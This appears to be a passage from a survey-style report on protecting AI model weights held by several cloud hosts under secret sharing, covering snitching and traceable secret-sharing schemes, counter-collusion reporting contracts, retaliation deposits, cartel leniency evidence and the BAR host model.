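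An honest host can never hold this kind of proof, because it would have to take part in the theft to get one. Host C in the earlier example, which heard about the plan but was left out, could tell the owner what it knew but couldn't prove it to the judge. The evidence has to come from a colluder that changes sides. Its decision depends on what the owner pays for the proof and on how its partners can retaliate. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) also considers retaliation. But the colluder doesn't have to be very likely to report. In the 2-of-3 example, the owner only needs to raise the chance of discovery from 15% to 20%.

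The scheme gives no protection if one company controls t of the hosts, or if t hosts trust each other enough that none would ever report. With a threshold of two, any pair of hosts with that much trust can defeat it. Companies that do business together in many markets may come close to this level of trust.

Colluders could also have an outsider solve the puzzles. If an intermediary they all trusted collected their random numbers, found the secret, sent it back and deleted everything else, no colluder would have a proof. The intermediary might itself expose the theft, but that risk would be smaller if it were a program with fixed rules.

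Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) designed a stronger version for this situation. In their version, collusion leaves a proof even if the colluders can use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract. Honest hosts also no longer have to compute any hashes jointly, so the owner can choose a hash function that is extremely slow inside MPC without slowing down the set-up.

### Tracing shares that are for sale

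*Traceable secret sharing* deals with a different kind of leak, in which some hosts sell their shares but have too few to rebuild the secret themselves. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a buyer who advertises online for shares of somebody's data, offers a large reward, and promises the sellers anonymity. The sellers' shares go into a program called a reconstruction box. Anyone who adds enough other shares gets the secret, but the shares inside the box stay hidden.

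The owner can get hold of the box and find out whose shares it contains by testing how it responds to false ones. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, hosts 1, 2 and 3 held the shares 72, 1 and 31 of the secret 42 on a 101-position clock. If the owner feeds the box host 2's true share, 1, the output is 42 whichever of the other two shares is inside. If the owner feeds it a 2 instead, a box with host 1's share gives 41 and a box with host 3's share gives 45, so the owner can tell which host leaked.

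To convince a judge, the owner also needs evidence it couldn't have made up, since it could have built such a box from its own records. Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, developed more efficient schemes, and several groups have since tried to fix their remaining weaknesses. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) objected that the earlier schemes assume all the shares are valid, and added ways to check them. Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Public Tracing*, let a group of shareholders do the tracing and anyone verify the result. An owner with only three hosts would have to rely on the suspected hosts themselves to do the tracing.

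A more basic difficulty is that whoever builds the box can try to make it hard to test. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) found that it is easy to build boxes that no earlier scheme can trace. They proposed a stricter definition and schemes that meet it, one of which needs only standard cryptography. In *TSS-PV*, Luong, Park and colleagues (2025) describe how, when a scheme publishes data for checking shares, a box can use that data to recognise and reject the owner's false shares. A box might also remember earlier inputs and stop answering when they are inconsistent. In *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Farràs and Guiot (2026) prove an impossibility result for boxes with such memory.

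The newer schemes also cover more complicated arrangements than t-of-n, such as the earlier example in which a theft needs A's share and either B's or C's. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) presents one such scheme.

Tracing would make it riskier for a single host to offer its share to strangers. It would do little about the collusion that an owner of model weights has most reason to fear, because two hosts in a 2-of-3 arrangement can pool their shares without a box. If a foreign government quietly bought two shares, the owner would have nothing to test, and the rebuilt weights would be the same whichever two hosts sold their shares. Dziembowski and colleagues add that earlier traceable schemes don't cover hosts that use MPC to compute on their shares without revealing them.

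### Why provable collusion conflicts with running the model

A secret protected by snitching is locked until somebody solves the puzzles, so hosts that held a model in this form couldn't run it. If one host solved them, it could read the weights. If the hosts solved them jointly, they would have to compute far more joint hashes than the scheme assumes they can. The owner could also give them ordinary shares for inference, but colluders could pool those and ignore the puzzles.

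A better design would not fully remove the conflict, because it follows from the definition of punishability, which covers any information about the secret, however small. In the formal test, the colluders name two possible secrets, the owner shares one, and the colluders try to tell which it was. If they can, one of them must end up with proof of the collusion.

Suppose the secret is a model, and the hosts can run it efficiently inside MPC until they hold shares of an answer. They could enter a question that the two models answer differently, then combine the shares themselves instead of sending them to a user. They would then know which model they had. No host would have done any hashing on its own machine, so none would have a proof. A scheme that allows this kind of inference therefore can't be punishable in the 2024 sense.

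Weakening the definition to cover only theft of the complete weights wouldn't help much. With additive shares, rebuilding a weight means adding three numbers, while running the model means adding and multiplying billions of them. Hosts that can run the model inside MPC can also rebuild the weights there, without anyone seeing another host's share. Making joint inference more efficient also makes it easier for the hosts to collude without leaving proof.

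Joint queries are even harder to make provable, because the hosts carry out the same steps as they would for a paying customer. The owner could require a customer's signature on every prompt, but t colluding hosts control enough of the software to skip the check. For now this problem matters less than pooling because joint queries are so slow, but faster protocols would make it more serious.

None of the snitching or traceable schemes described here solves either problem. Dziembowski and colleagues come no closer than suggesting private information retrieval, in which several servers look up a database entry for a user without learning which one, and they leave it for future work. Traceable schemes don't depend on MPC being slow, so they don't conflict with inference in the same way, but they are meant for groups too small to rebuild the secret.

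An owner could prevent both kinds of collusion by keeping one of the required shares itself. The hosts could not rebuild the weights or run a query without that share, so the owner would not need proof of collusion. But the owner would have to help compute every token, which is much of the work it wanted the hosts to do.

Snitching is better suited to weights that hosts only store. An owner could use it for a backup copy or for a model it plans to publish on a fixed date.

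## Contracts that reward a host for reporting collusion

Proof of a theft helps the owner only if a colluder gains by handing it over. The owner could arrange this in its hosting contracts by promising a reward to the first host that proves collusion and charging the others a penalty. Each host would then worry that its partner will report first.

The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. A contract can put two companies in this position by setting what each pays or receives for each combination of their choices.

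### Three contracts for two clouds

In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Changyu Dong's team at Newcastle University used this method to protect a client that can't check a calculation itself. The client hires two cloud companies to do the same calculation and compares their results. But the companies could skip the work by agreeing to send the same false result.

Suppose the client pays each cloud $100, and the calculation costs a cloud $60. Each cloud also deposits $400. If the clouds' results differ, a trusted third party repeats the calculation for $250 and decides who cheated. A cloud that cheated loses its deposit. That money covers the third party's fee, and the rest goes to the other cloud if it was honest.

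| | Cloud 2 sends the correct result | Cloud 2 sends the false result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloud 1 sends the correct result** | Each gains $40 | Cloud 1 gains $190, Cloud 2 loses $400 |
| **Cloud 1 sends the false result** | Cloud 1 loses $400, Cloud 2 gains $190 | Each gains $100 |

The clouds would earn more by cheating together than by working honestly. But a cloud that expects its partner to cheat can earn even more by sending the correct result, so neither can trust the other. Honest work is the only equilibrium as long as the deposit exceeds the cost of the calculation plus the third party's fee, which is $310 here.

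The clouds can escape this dilemma with a secret contract of their own. The cloud that proposes colluding (the leader) promises the other (the follower) a $20 bribe. Each cloud also locks up another $600, which goes to the other cloud if only the one that deposited it breaks the agreement.

| | Follower sends the correct result | Follower sends the false result |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader sends the correct result** | Each gains $40 | Leader loses $430, follower gains $220 |
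| **Leader sends the false result** | Leader gains $200, follower loses $410 | Leader gains $80, follower gains $120 |

Each cloud now does better by sending the false result, whatever the other does. The client could respond with another contract, but the clouds could then counter that one too. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* (2017) calls this an endless loop.

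The client's third contract avoids the loop because it doesn't require either cloud to break the collusion agreement. The first cloud to report collusion gets its lost deposit back, plus a reward. The follower waits until the leader has committed to colluding, signs the client's contract, and then signs the collusion contract. It sends the false result as agreed, so it doesn't lose its $600, and separately gives the client the correct result.

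| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody colludes | gains $40 | gains $40 |
| Both collude and neither reports | gains $80 | gains $120 |
| Both collude and the follower reports | loses $420 | gains $210 |
| The follower reports a collusion that never happened | gains $40 | loses $210 |

The follower does best by reporting, and a leader that foresees this never proposes the collusion. If the follower did report, the client would pay $650 to the traitor and $250 to the third party but collect $800 in deposits, so the correct result would cost it $100, half of what two honest clouds would charge. This analysis assumes that the colluders can't punish the report itself, which Kelkar and colleagues don't assume.

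The Newcastle team ran the contracts on the public Ethereum blockchain. The first contract cost $0.65 in total, or $0.88 with a dispute. The clouds' contract cost $0.42 and the traitor's cost $0.53. The test measured only fees, so it doesn't show whether companies would behave as the theory predicts. The deposits would be a larger expense, since a cloud with many clients would need enough cash to cover all its deposits at once.

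### Why theft needs a different kind of evidence

These contracts deter false results, which a client can catch by comparing two answers or having a third party recompute one. Hosts that pool their shares still give correct answers, so a third party could recompute every answer without finding anything wrong, and neither host would lose its deposit.

Knowledge of the secret can instead serve as evidence of collusion. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) uses this evidence to protect private information retrieval. In that setting, servers could work out which database entry a user wanted by comparing the queries they received.

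The paper starts with a guessing game. An organiser picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, and splits it into two shares, one for each player. The first player to announce the correct bit wins $2 and the other loses $4. A wrong guess also costs $4, so a player who guesses blindly loses $1 on average. If the players pool their shares, both know the bit, but only one can announce it first. If they are equally fast, each still loses $1 on average. If one is slower, that player expects to lose more and has no reason to collude.

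In the servers' game, each server decides whether to collude, then whether to give its partners its true query or a false one, and finally whether to report. The first server to report keeps its service fee and avoids the penalty, while its partners lose their fees and pay the penalty.

The last step determines the others. Servers that have learned the secret all rush to report, because a silent server is sure to pay if its partner reports. If k servers are equally fast, each has a (k − 1)/k chance of losing the race. Colluding is therefore not worthwhile if

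service fee + (k − 1)/k × penalty > V

where V is what the secret is worth to each server. Only two kinds of equilibrium remain. Either the servers refuse to collude, or they go through the motions with false queries and learn nothing.

In the 2-of-3 example, each colluder gains $10 billion, so the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion if the fee is negligible. The chance that an outsider discovers the theft no longer matters, because the colluders expose each other. If the loser of the race to report bore the full $50 billion sanction and the winner bore none, each host would expect to lose $25 billion instead of $7.5 billion. Escaping the penalty is enough reason to report, so the owner wouldn't have to pay a reward.

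### Why repeated collusion needs many hosts

A reward becomes necessary when the same servers can collude repeatedly and don't know which time will be the last. They can agree not to report each other and to exclude any server that does, so a server that reports another loses its share of future secrets. The reward has to make up for that loss.

Gong, Henry and colleagues reduce the loss by having many servers available and choosing a few at random for each query. A traitor then rarely meets the same partner again. If there are N servers and each query uses two, the reward must exceed

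δ/(1 − δ) × V/(N − 1)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a secret worth $10 billion to each server, this comes to $45 billion for three servers and about $9 million for 10,000. The method suits blockchains, which have thousands of interchangeable computers, much better than frontier models, which few companies can host.

One proposal for a small number of servers is to replace all of them at set times. Each group then knows when its last chance to collude will come, and its members can't rely on each other's future cooperation. With model weights, however, every replacement leaves former hosts that may have kept their old shares.

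### Penalties for innocent hosts

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) adapts the race to secrets that some of the hosts can rebuild without the others. In its first mechanism, the first host to prove that it knows something about the secret gets the reward, and all the other hosts pay the penalty. Hosts that took no part in the theft pay too, because the judge can't tell them apart from the colluders.

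The mechanism deters collusion if

(penalty + service fee − reward)/2 > V

The formula divides by two because the slower of two rational colluders has at most an even chance of winning the race. If V is $10 billion and fees are ignored, the penalty must exceed the reward by more than $20 billion.

The race works only if every group that could steal the secret includes at least two rational hosts. It therefore tolerates up to t − 2 malicious hosts, which may do anything, whatever it costs them. With t − 1 malicious hosts, the one rational member of the group can take the secret, report the theft and collect the reward without racing anyone. Up to n − t innocent hosts then pay the penalty.

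| | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hosts the mechanism tolerates | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent hosts it may penalise if there is one more | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a hacker controls host B in the 2-of-3 arrangement and sends B's share to A. A rebuilds the weights and reports the theft, and B and C must each pay more than $20 billion. C did nothing wrong and had no way to protect itself. If C put the chance of this at 1% a year, it would want at least $200 million a year in extra fees, and its board might refuse to sign such a contract at any price. 3-of-3 avoids this problem because rebuilding the weights requires every host's share, so there is no uninvolved host to penalize.

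No better rule would solve this for 2-of-3. If A reports and the other two stay silent, the judge has the same evidence whether A colluded with B or with C, so it can't punish either without risking punishing an innocent host. Punishing A would be safe, but then A wouldn't report. Gong, Kate and colleagues prove that the same difficulty affects every threshold scheme with more hosts than the threshold.

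Their second mechanism changes which groups can rebuild the secret, so that the judge can identify the other colluders from the hosts that report. In one example, seven hosts form seven groups of three, and any two hosts share exactly one group. If hosts 1 and 4 report, their partner must be host 5. When too many hosts report, the last to report pays, which discourages members of other groups from reporting to confuse the judge. An innocent host never pays, even if two hosts are malicious, but the mechanism deters collusion only if no host is malicious.

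In a simpler arrangement of this kind, an owner could split the weights between hosts A and B, and split them again, with new random numbers, between hosts C and D. If A proved that it had the weights, suspicion would fall on B alone. The model would still be available if any one host failed, as with 2-of-3, but the owner would have to pay for a fourth host. A malicious host could still help its partner steal the weights.

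### Evidence from price-fixing cartels

Competition authorities have used the same idea for decades. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has given automatic immunity to the first company to report a cartel before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year under the previous policy to more than one a month.

In theory, immunity could also encourage cartels. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo showed in 2003 that cartel members expect to pay lower fines if they can confess after an investigation starts. Giancarlo Spagnolo showed in 2004 that an authority could avoid this problem by giving leniency only to the first company to report, and could deter more cartels by paying that company a reward from the others' fines.

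Laboratory experiments have tested immunity and rewards separately, with mixed results. In a 2007 experiment by Jose Apesteguia, Martin Dufwenberg and Reinhard Selten, groups of three participants played the role of companies that could agree on prices and then report each other. Immunity reduced collusion compared with ordinary fines, but giving the reporter a share of the others' fines did not reduce it further.

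Maria Bigoni and colleagues found a clearer benefit from rewards in 2012. Their participants set prices in pairs over many rounds, with a 10% chance in each round that the authority would discover a cartel. Immunity deterred some cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When reporters also received a reward, they reported cartels systematically and prices fell. Unlike participants in the first experiment, these participants met the same partner repeatedly, so the reward had to overcome more trust between them. Hosts that work together for years are closer to this case.

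In another experiment, which the same group published in 2015, large fines deterred collusion even when the authority could not discover it by itself. The effect was stronger with immunity, which suggests that participants feared betrayal. Both race designs depend on this fear.

Evidence from real cartels is harder to interpret, because nobody can count the ones that remain secret. Nathan Miller (2009) studied two decades of US cases and found that discoveries rose just after the 1993 reform and then fell below their earlier level. This is the pattern we would expect if the reform both exposed existing cartels and discouraged new ones. Using a model, Miller estimated that the pattern came from a 62% higher rate of detection and a 59% lower rate of cartel formation. Steffen Brenner (2009) examined 61 European cartels and found that the EU's first leniency programme shortened investigations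 by about a year and a half. He found no clear sign that it deterred cartels.

An increase of 62% would raise the example's detection probability from 15% to 24%, more than the 20% needed to deter two hosts. But immunity would be worth less to a host than to a cartel member. The US leniency policy covers antitrust crimes, not the theft of trade secrets. The owner could drop its own claims, but prosecutors could still charge the host, and other customers could still leave after the host admitted to stealing from one of them.

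Suppose a host that reports still loses $25 billion, half of the full sanction. If it expects its partner to stay silent, staying silent costs it an expected $7.5 billion, so the owner would have to pay it more than $17.5 billion to report. If it expects its partner to report, silence costs it $50 billion, so it would report without payment. Partial immunity can therefore lead colluders either to race to report or to trust each other to stay silent, depending on what each expects.

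### Reporting before any theft takes place

A host that reports a proposal to collude admits to much less than one that reports a completed theft. *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* (Wang, Ren and Song, 2026) proposes a public contract that lets a cloud report such an offer before it signs any agreement with the other cloud, when it has no deposit to lose.

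Like the Newcastle contracts, the scheme is designed for clouds that might send false results. Wang and colleagues argue that deposits alone stop working when two clouds handle many tasks together, because the clouds come to trust each other and the profit from collusion adds up. They add a reputation certificate, which the outsourcing contract updates automatically based on each cloud's behaviour and which clients check before assigning new work. A cloud that cheats risks losing future business, which Wang and colleagues assume is worth much more than the profit from repeated collusion.

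Both conditions hold less well for model weights. Unlike a false result, a secret exchange of shares can't be recorded in the certificate until somebody proves it happened. Future business also may not be worth more than the theft, since each colluder in the example gains $10 billion at once.

Early reporting looks more useful, because even a 5% chance that the other host would report an approach was enough to deter the first host in the example. But the evidence would be weaker, because a host that has only received a proposal can't prove that it knows the weights and can show the owner only messages or recordings. Gong, Henry and colleagues assume that a colluder could fabricate such messages, which would also let a genuine colluder deny sending real ones. An owner could still investigate after an unproven report, or move its next model to other hosts, but shouldn't impose a multibillion-dollar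 penalty based on it.

### False and staged reports

A large reward also attracts hosts that have no collusion to report. Both race designs fine a host for a wrong report, so guessing loses money on average. A host that already knows something about the secret from another source is harder to catch. To catch such a host, Gong, Kate and colleagues have the owner also share one or more random decoys, in shuffled order. The host must say which shares it used, and if it didn't collude, it can't tell whether those shares belong to the real secret or a decoy.

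A decoy as large as a frontier model would double the data each host has to store. A test that needs less storage would ask the reporter for the exact values of, say, 100 weights that the judge picks at random. A host that had only its own share, or had merely trained an imitation of the model, would have practically no chance of getting them all right. If the owner had built its model from a public one, the judge would have to choose weights that differ from the public version.

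The owner could cheat too. It knows the weights, so it could give them to one host, which could then accuse the others. Gong, Kate and colleagues discourage this by charging the owner a service fee for each host. With n hosts, the fee must exceed the reward divided by n − 1, or $0.5 billion per host for three hosts and a $1 billion reward. But the fee works only if the penalties go to someone other than the owner, because it would be a minor expense for an owner that collected more than $20 billion from each accused host.

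Two hosts might also steal the weights together, then have one report the other and share the reward. They would keep their copies of the weights, so together they would gain the $20 billion prize and the reward, and lose one penalty. The scheme is therefore unprofitable if the penalty exceeds the reward by more than $20 billion, which is the same condition that makes the first mechanism work for two hosts. With a $1 billion reward, the penalty must be above $21 billion. A specialist host worth $10 billion couldn't pay that much, so the scheme would still be profitable if that host were the one reported.

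### Who can judge a claim about secret weights

The owner is the obvious judge of a report because it can check a claim about the weights immediately. But it also has to pay the reward, so it might reject a valid report, and it might accept a false one to get out of an expensive hosting contract. An independent judge would be fairer, but it should be able to rule without seeing the model.

Cryptography can let a judge check a reporter's claim without seeing the secret. Before distributing the shares, the owner publishes commitments, which hide their contents but prevent the owner from changing them later. A reporter submits its claim as a commitment too. The owner then gives the judge a zero-knowledge proof, which shows whether the claim matches the real secret without revealing either. In the test by Gong, Henry and colleagues on Ethereum, filing an accusation cost $0.41 and checking a zero-knowledge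 proof cost $4.20, although their proofs concerned database queries rather than a model.

If the owner isn't available, the accused hosts can produce the proof themselves. Gong, Kate and colleagues suggest giving them several weeks, in case they are offline or under attack. A host that doesn't respond in time counts as guilty, so a short deadline would let an accuser win by disrupting the accused hosts' networks.

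A correct claim proves that the reporter knows the weights, but not how it got them. It may have colluded with another host, hacked that host, or bribed one of the owner's engineers. The judge could also ask for the other host's share, but the owner normally knows every share and could have supplied it. Gong, Kate and colleagues therefore suggest creating the shares in a joint computation that hides them from the owner. Then A's knowledge of B's share would point to B, unless A had hacked B. But if A and B had rebuilt the weights in a joint computation, A wouldn't have B's share to show. The snitching scheme of Dziembowski and colleagues covers that case, but it doesn't work for weights in use.

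## How colluders can punish a host that reports them

Reporting contracts rely on the colluders' fear of each other, but colluders who have read the contract can remove that fear by agreeing to punish anyone who reports. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion and compare it to omertà, the Mafia's code of silence. The colluders have the advantage of moving last because the owner must publish its contract before they write theirs.

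### Why a simple reporting contract works at first

Kelkar and colleagues develop their analysis through three games. In the first, each host only decides whether to collude. If enough hosts do, each colluder gains V; otherwise nobody gains. In the 2-of-3 example, V is $2.5 billion, net of the expected sanction. Collusion between two hosts is a Nash equilibrium because a host that backs out would lose its $2.5 billion and gain nothing.

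The second game adds the owner's contract, which takes a deposit from every host and rewards anyone who submits a cryptographic proof of collusion. After the theft, the colluders who have the proof simultaneously decide whether to report. Reports are anonymous, and the contract can't pay out more than the hosts deposited.

The simplest version needs deposits slightly larger than V, say $2.6 billion. If any report arrives, every host loses its deposit. A single reporter receives $2.8 billion, but if two or more reports arrive, nobody gets a reward.

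The proof that this prevents the theft works backward from the last decision, which is whether to report. Suppose A and B have pooled their shares and both plan to stay silent. A can then gain $0.2 billion by reporting, so silence isn't an equilibrium. If anyone reports, at least one colluder gets no reward and loses $2.6 billion, more than it gained from the theft. That host can foresee that it would do better by staying honest, so it refuses to join.

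### How a second deposit restores silence

In the third game, the colluders can write a contract of their own before the theft. Suppose A and B each lock up a further $0.3 billion as a retaliation deposit, and their contract destroys both deposits if anyone reports. Reporting would then earn A $0.2 billion but cost it $0.3 billion, so A stays silent, as does B, even though the contract against collusion holds $2.6 billion from each host.

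Kelkar and colleagues prove that colluders can use retaliation deposits to defeat any reporting contract. If n hosts each deposit D, the contract can pay out at most nD. A reporter also loses its own deposit, so it can't gain more than (n − 1)D. If each colluder would forfeit a retaliation deposit of (n − 1)D after any report, reporting never pays and every colluder keeps V. They prove only that silence becomes an equilibrium, but hosts that had negotiated such a contract could presumably also agree to stay silent.

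Anonymous reporting doesn't change the result, because the colluders' contract punishes everybody regardless of who reported. A proof that identifies all the colluders doesn't help either, because the theorem covers n-of-n arrangements, where the owner already knows that every host took part.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026), a design for groups of robots, relies on anonymity to protect robots that report their partners. A robot uses a one-time address to pay a reporting deposit and collect its reward, so its partners can't trace the money. The paper concludes that robots can report without risk of retaliation. That is true if their partners punish only a traitor they can identify, but not if any report destroys every colluder's deposit. Anonymity also fails when only two hosts collude, because if A reports, B knows that it didn't make the report itself and can work out that A did.

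The owner could add its own money to the reward, which the paper's model doesn't allow. But the colluders could read the amount in the contract and lock up more.

A threat to destroy everybody's deposit may not be credible if the colluder who carries it out would lose its own deposit too. Kelkar and colleagues describe ways to make it credible. The colluders' contract could pay a small fee to any outsider who shows that someone has reported. It could also give the forfeited money to colluders who don't have the proof, so that they would gain by triggering the penalty.

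### How large a retaliation deposit the owner can withstand

No contract withstands every retaliation deposit, but the owner can force colluders to lock up more. In the main design by Kelkar and colleagues, each host deposits slightly more than V + γ, where γ is an extra amount the owner chooses. A lone reporter receives about t(V + γ), and again nobody gets a reward if two or more reports arrive. This contract withstands retaliation deposits of up to (t − 1)γ each.

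In the 2-of-3 example, a γ of $1 billion brings each host's deposit to just over $3.5 billion and the reward to about $7 billion. The table includes the $2.5 billion that A and B each gain from the theft.

| After A and B pool their shares | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports | gains $2.5 billion | gains $2.5 billion | gains nothing |
| Only A reports | gains $6 billion | loses $1 billion | loses $3.5 billion |
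| A and B both report | loses $1 billion | loses $1 billion | loses $3.5 billion |

A retaliation deposit of $1 billion is too small to keep A silent, because reporting earns A an extra $3.5 billion. The hosts could instead plan for A to report and for B to receive A's deposit as compensation. But B loses slightly more than $1 billion, so B refuses to join.

But if A locks up a little more than $1 billion, that second plan works. A reports, collects the reward and compensates B for its loss. The pair keep nearly all of their $5 billion gain, because the reward returns the deposits they forfeited. To stay silent, each would need a retaliation deposit of about $3.5 billion. C, which did nothing wrong, loses $3.5 billion if anyone reports.

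The owner can't do much better with deposits of the same size. If only one colluder has the proof, Kelkar and colleagues show that a retaliation deposit of (t − 1)γ defeats any contract with deposits of up to V + γ. The colluder with the proof locks up this amount, and any report sends γ to each of its partners. It therefore stays silent unless reporting would earn it more than it forfeits. If it does report, its partners break even at worst, because V from the theft and γ from the reporter cover their lost deposits.

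When several colluders have the proof, the same limit applies to contracts with a reporting equilibrium in which the colluders gain in total. Whether another kind of contract could do better is an open question.

The method works best for large groups. If 1,000 parties must all collude, an extra $1,000 deposit from each withstands retaliation deposits of almost $1 million. With 2-of-3 sharing, the owner needs an extra dollar from every host to withstand each dollar of retaliation deposit. Requiring all three hosts to collude helps somewhat. If the prize were then $31 billion, each host would gain about $2.8 billion from colluding, and deposits of just over $3.8 billion would withstand retaliation deposits of $2 billion.

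Colluders might not need retaliation deposits if they can report jointly. Before the theft, A and B could set up a program that files one report from a shared account and splits the reward, provided nobody else reports. Under the simplest contract, each would gain $2.5 billion from the theft, lose its $2.6 billion deposit and receive $1.4 billion as its share of the reward, for a profit of $1.3 billion. The $3.5 billion deposits would fail in the same way. To prevent this, Kelkar and colleagues raise the deposit to slightly more than V × t/(t − 1) + γ, which is $6 billion for two colluding hosts. The owner could instead require reporters to prove that they alone control their accounts.

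All of these figures count lost deposits as the colluders' only cost from a report. In practice, a proven theft could also lead to the $50 billion sanction, which would make staged and joint reports unattractive. But the sanction would also deter genuine reports unless the owner and the authorities spared the reporter, and a host would have to give up its anonymity to ask them to do so.

### Whether hosts would lock up the money

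The three hosts in the example would together have to lock up about $10.5 billion while they held shares of the model. At a discount factor of 0.9, a deposit that earned no interest would cost each host $350 million a year, which the owner would probably have to cover with higher fees. The total of about $1 billion a year is much less than the $5 billion in extra profit that would keep the same hosts honest without deposits. The owner could also build up the deposits by withholding fees. Each host's $3.5 billion deposit equals about four months of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Amazon, or six months of those to Microsoft.

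A specialist host worth $10 billion might not be able to lock up a third of its value. Borrowing the money wouldn't solve this because, as Kelkar and colleagues point out, the lender would risk losing the deposit and have little reason to make the loan.

Colluders need retaliation deposits only if they decide to steal, but they have to keep the deposits secret. A listed company would have to explain a missing $1 billion to its auditors, and more of its staff would have to know about the plan.

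No court would enforce the penalty, but a smart contract could. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* gives the example of a vending machine, which would work just as reliably if it sold heroin instead of soda. Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016) warned in *The Ring of Gyges* that criminals could use smart contracts to help leak confidential information.

Legal scholars have considered the same possibility for price-fixing cartels. Schrepel, in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, argues that a public blockchain helps companies trust each other because they all see the same records and can't hide any. According to *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, blockchain agreements also hide who takes part, and no user can change or stop them.

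But records that reassure the colluders could also alert the owner. Anyone watching a public blockchain could notice a program that holds billions of dollars and would destroy the money if someone reported to the owner's contract. The colluders would have to disguise its terms or find a private intermediary, which might expose them.

Large hosts may be able to punish each other without a contract. Suppose A and B each earn $350 million a year from their other dealings with each other, and would end those dealings if either reported the collusion. At a discount factor of 0.9, that business is worth $3.5 billion to each host, as much as the retaliation deposit needed to keep them silent. They don't have to lock up any money, and there is no secret agreement for an investigator to find.

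Gong (2025), in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, points out that even a retaliation contract is weaker than complete trust. Gong also led the work on the two earlier designs in which colluders race to report. If coalition members would never harm each other, those designs can only limit the coalition's size, and only when the secret loses value as more parties learn it. Model weights do lose value this way, because copies of a model compete with each other, but limiting the coalition's size does little to help an owner whose weights two hosts can steal.

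### Reporting after the retaliation deposit is returned

A colluder could avoid the penalty by reporting only after it gets its retaliation deposit back. Kelkar and colleagues use this idea to protect one kind of service against retaliation deposits of any size. In their example, several servers jointly sign documents for customers and record every request in a public log. A customer might pay extra for an unrecorded signature, but a valid signature missing from the log would prove the collusion.

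The servers leave their deposits with the owner's contract for as long as they provide the service, and the customer can report them at any time, so the servers would have to hold the customer's retaliation deposit indefinitely too. Few customers would agree to that in exchange for a single signature.

Hosts don't fit this example well, because they are long-term partners and could leave their retaliation deposits in place for years. If they secretly ran queries for an outside customer, the customer would also lack proof, because a language model's answer has no signature a judge could check.

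Still, the owner can make retaliation more expensive by keeping its reward available for longer. At a discount factor of 0.9, locking up $3.5 billion without interest for 12 years costs a host about $2.5 billion, which is its whole gain from the theft. But honest hosts would also have to leave their deposits in place for that long, well after the model was out of date.

The owner might also keep a report secret until the reporter had recovered its retaliation deposit. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes everyone can see how many reports have arrived. But the reporter would have to trust the owner to stay quiet and pay later.

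### When the gain from collusion is unknown

The owner has to know roughly what a theft is worth, because the deposits must exceed V. Kelkar and colleagues begin with an easy case, a group of companies that jointly hold the key to a customer's cryptocurrency wallet. If the wallet contains W and t companies can steal it, V is W/t. If the customer adds money, the companies can increase their deposits.

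For other services, a useful estimate may be impossible. Someone who got a group of companies to sign two conflicting documents could gain almost any amount, depending on the documents. Kelkar and colleagues also suspect that no good reporting contract exists when the gain can change suddenly.

Model weights are closer to these harder cases. If the prize turned out to be $31 billion, each of two colluding hosts would gain $8 billion. Each could then lose its $3.5 billion deposit and still make $4.5 billion, even without a retaliation contract. An owner would have to reconsider the deposits before every release, because a new model can be worth far more than the last one.

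Kelkar and colleagues suggest treating the problem as insurance. The customer states the largest loss, W, that it wants to insure. A casino that buys random numbers from a group of companies, for example, knows better than they do how much it would lose if a gambler saw the numbers early. The companies make deposits as if V were W/t, and if someone proves collusion, the contract first pays the customer W. The customer pays a premium, which discourages it from making the companies lock up more money than necessary.

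Insurance would be expensive for a frontier model. The deposits have to cover both the customer's compensation and the reporter's reward, so each host must deposit slightly more than V × 2t/n + γ when t is more than half of n. If the owner insured $20 billion in a 2-of-3 arrangement, V would be $10 billion. With a γ of $1 billion, each host would have to deposit about $14.3 billion, which is more than some specialist hosts are worth.

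When a model is split 2-of-3, the customer who owns it could also profit by exaggerating its loss and sharing the payment with the colluders. Kelkar and colleagues argue that a customer can't profit this way, because the payment comes from the companies' deposits and the colluders gain only what the customer loses. But here the owner keeps its weights when the hosts copy them, and part of the payment comes from the innocent host. If the owner staged a theft with A and B, the three would forfeit $28.7 billion in deposits and receive about $42 billion, and C would pay the $13.3 billion difference.

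A more basic problem is that the owner knows the secret. Kelkar and colleagues distinguish between a wallet whose key only the companies hold and a backup of a key that the customer also knows. An AI developer is in the same position as the customer with the backup, who could help one of the companies make a false report. Kelkar and colleagues leave that case to future research.

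## When some hosts are hacked, some are honest and some seek profit

Retaliation deposits keep colluders silent only if every colluder minds losing money. Gong points out that the analysis by Kelkar and colleagues covers only rational parties, while the two earlier designs, in which colluders race to report, also cover malicious ones. An owner's hosts may well be a mixture. Hackers might control one, another might refuse to steal at any price, and the third might accept a bribe.

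### Three types of host

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues introduced the Byzantine, altruistic and rational (BAR) model for groups like this in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005). They were building a service in which students in a dormitory, or colleagues at work, back up each other's files. Some of the computers might be broken or hacked, and some users might try to save disk space by storing less than their share.

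| Type | Behaviour in the model | A host of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine | May do anything, for any reason | Hackers control it, a spy has infiltrated it, or it acts for a government |
| Altruistic | Follows the protocol even if breaking it would pay | Its rules forbid misusing a customer's model, whatever the profit |
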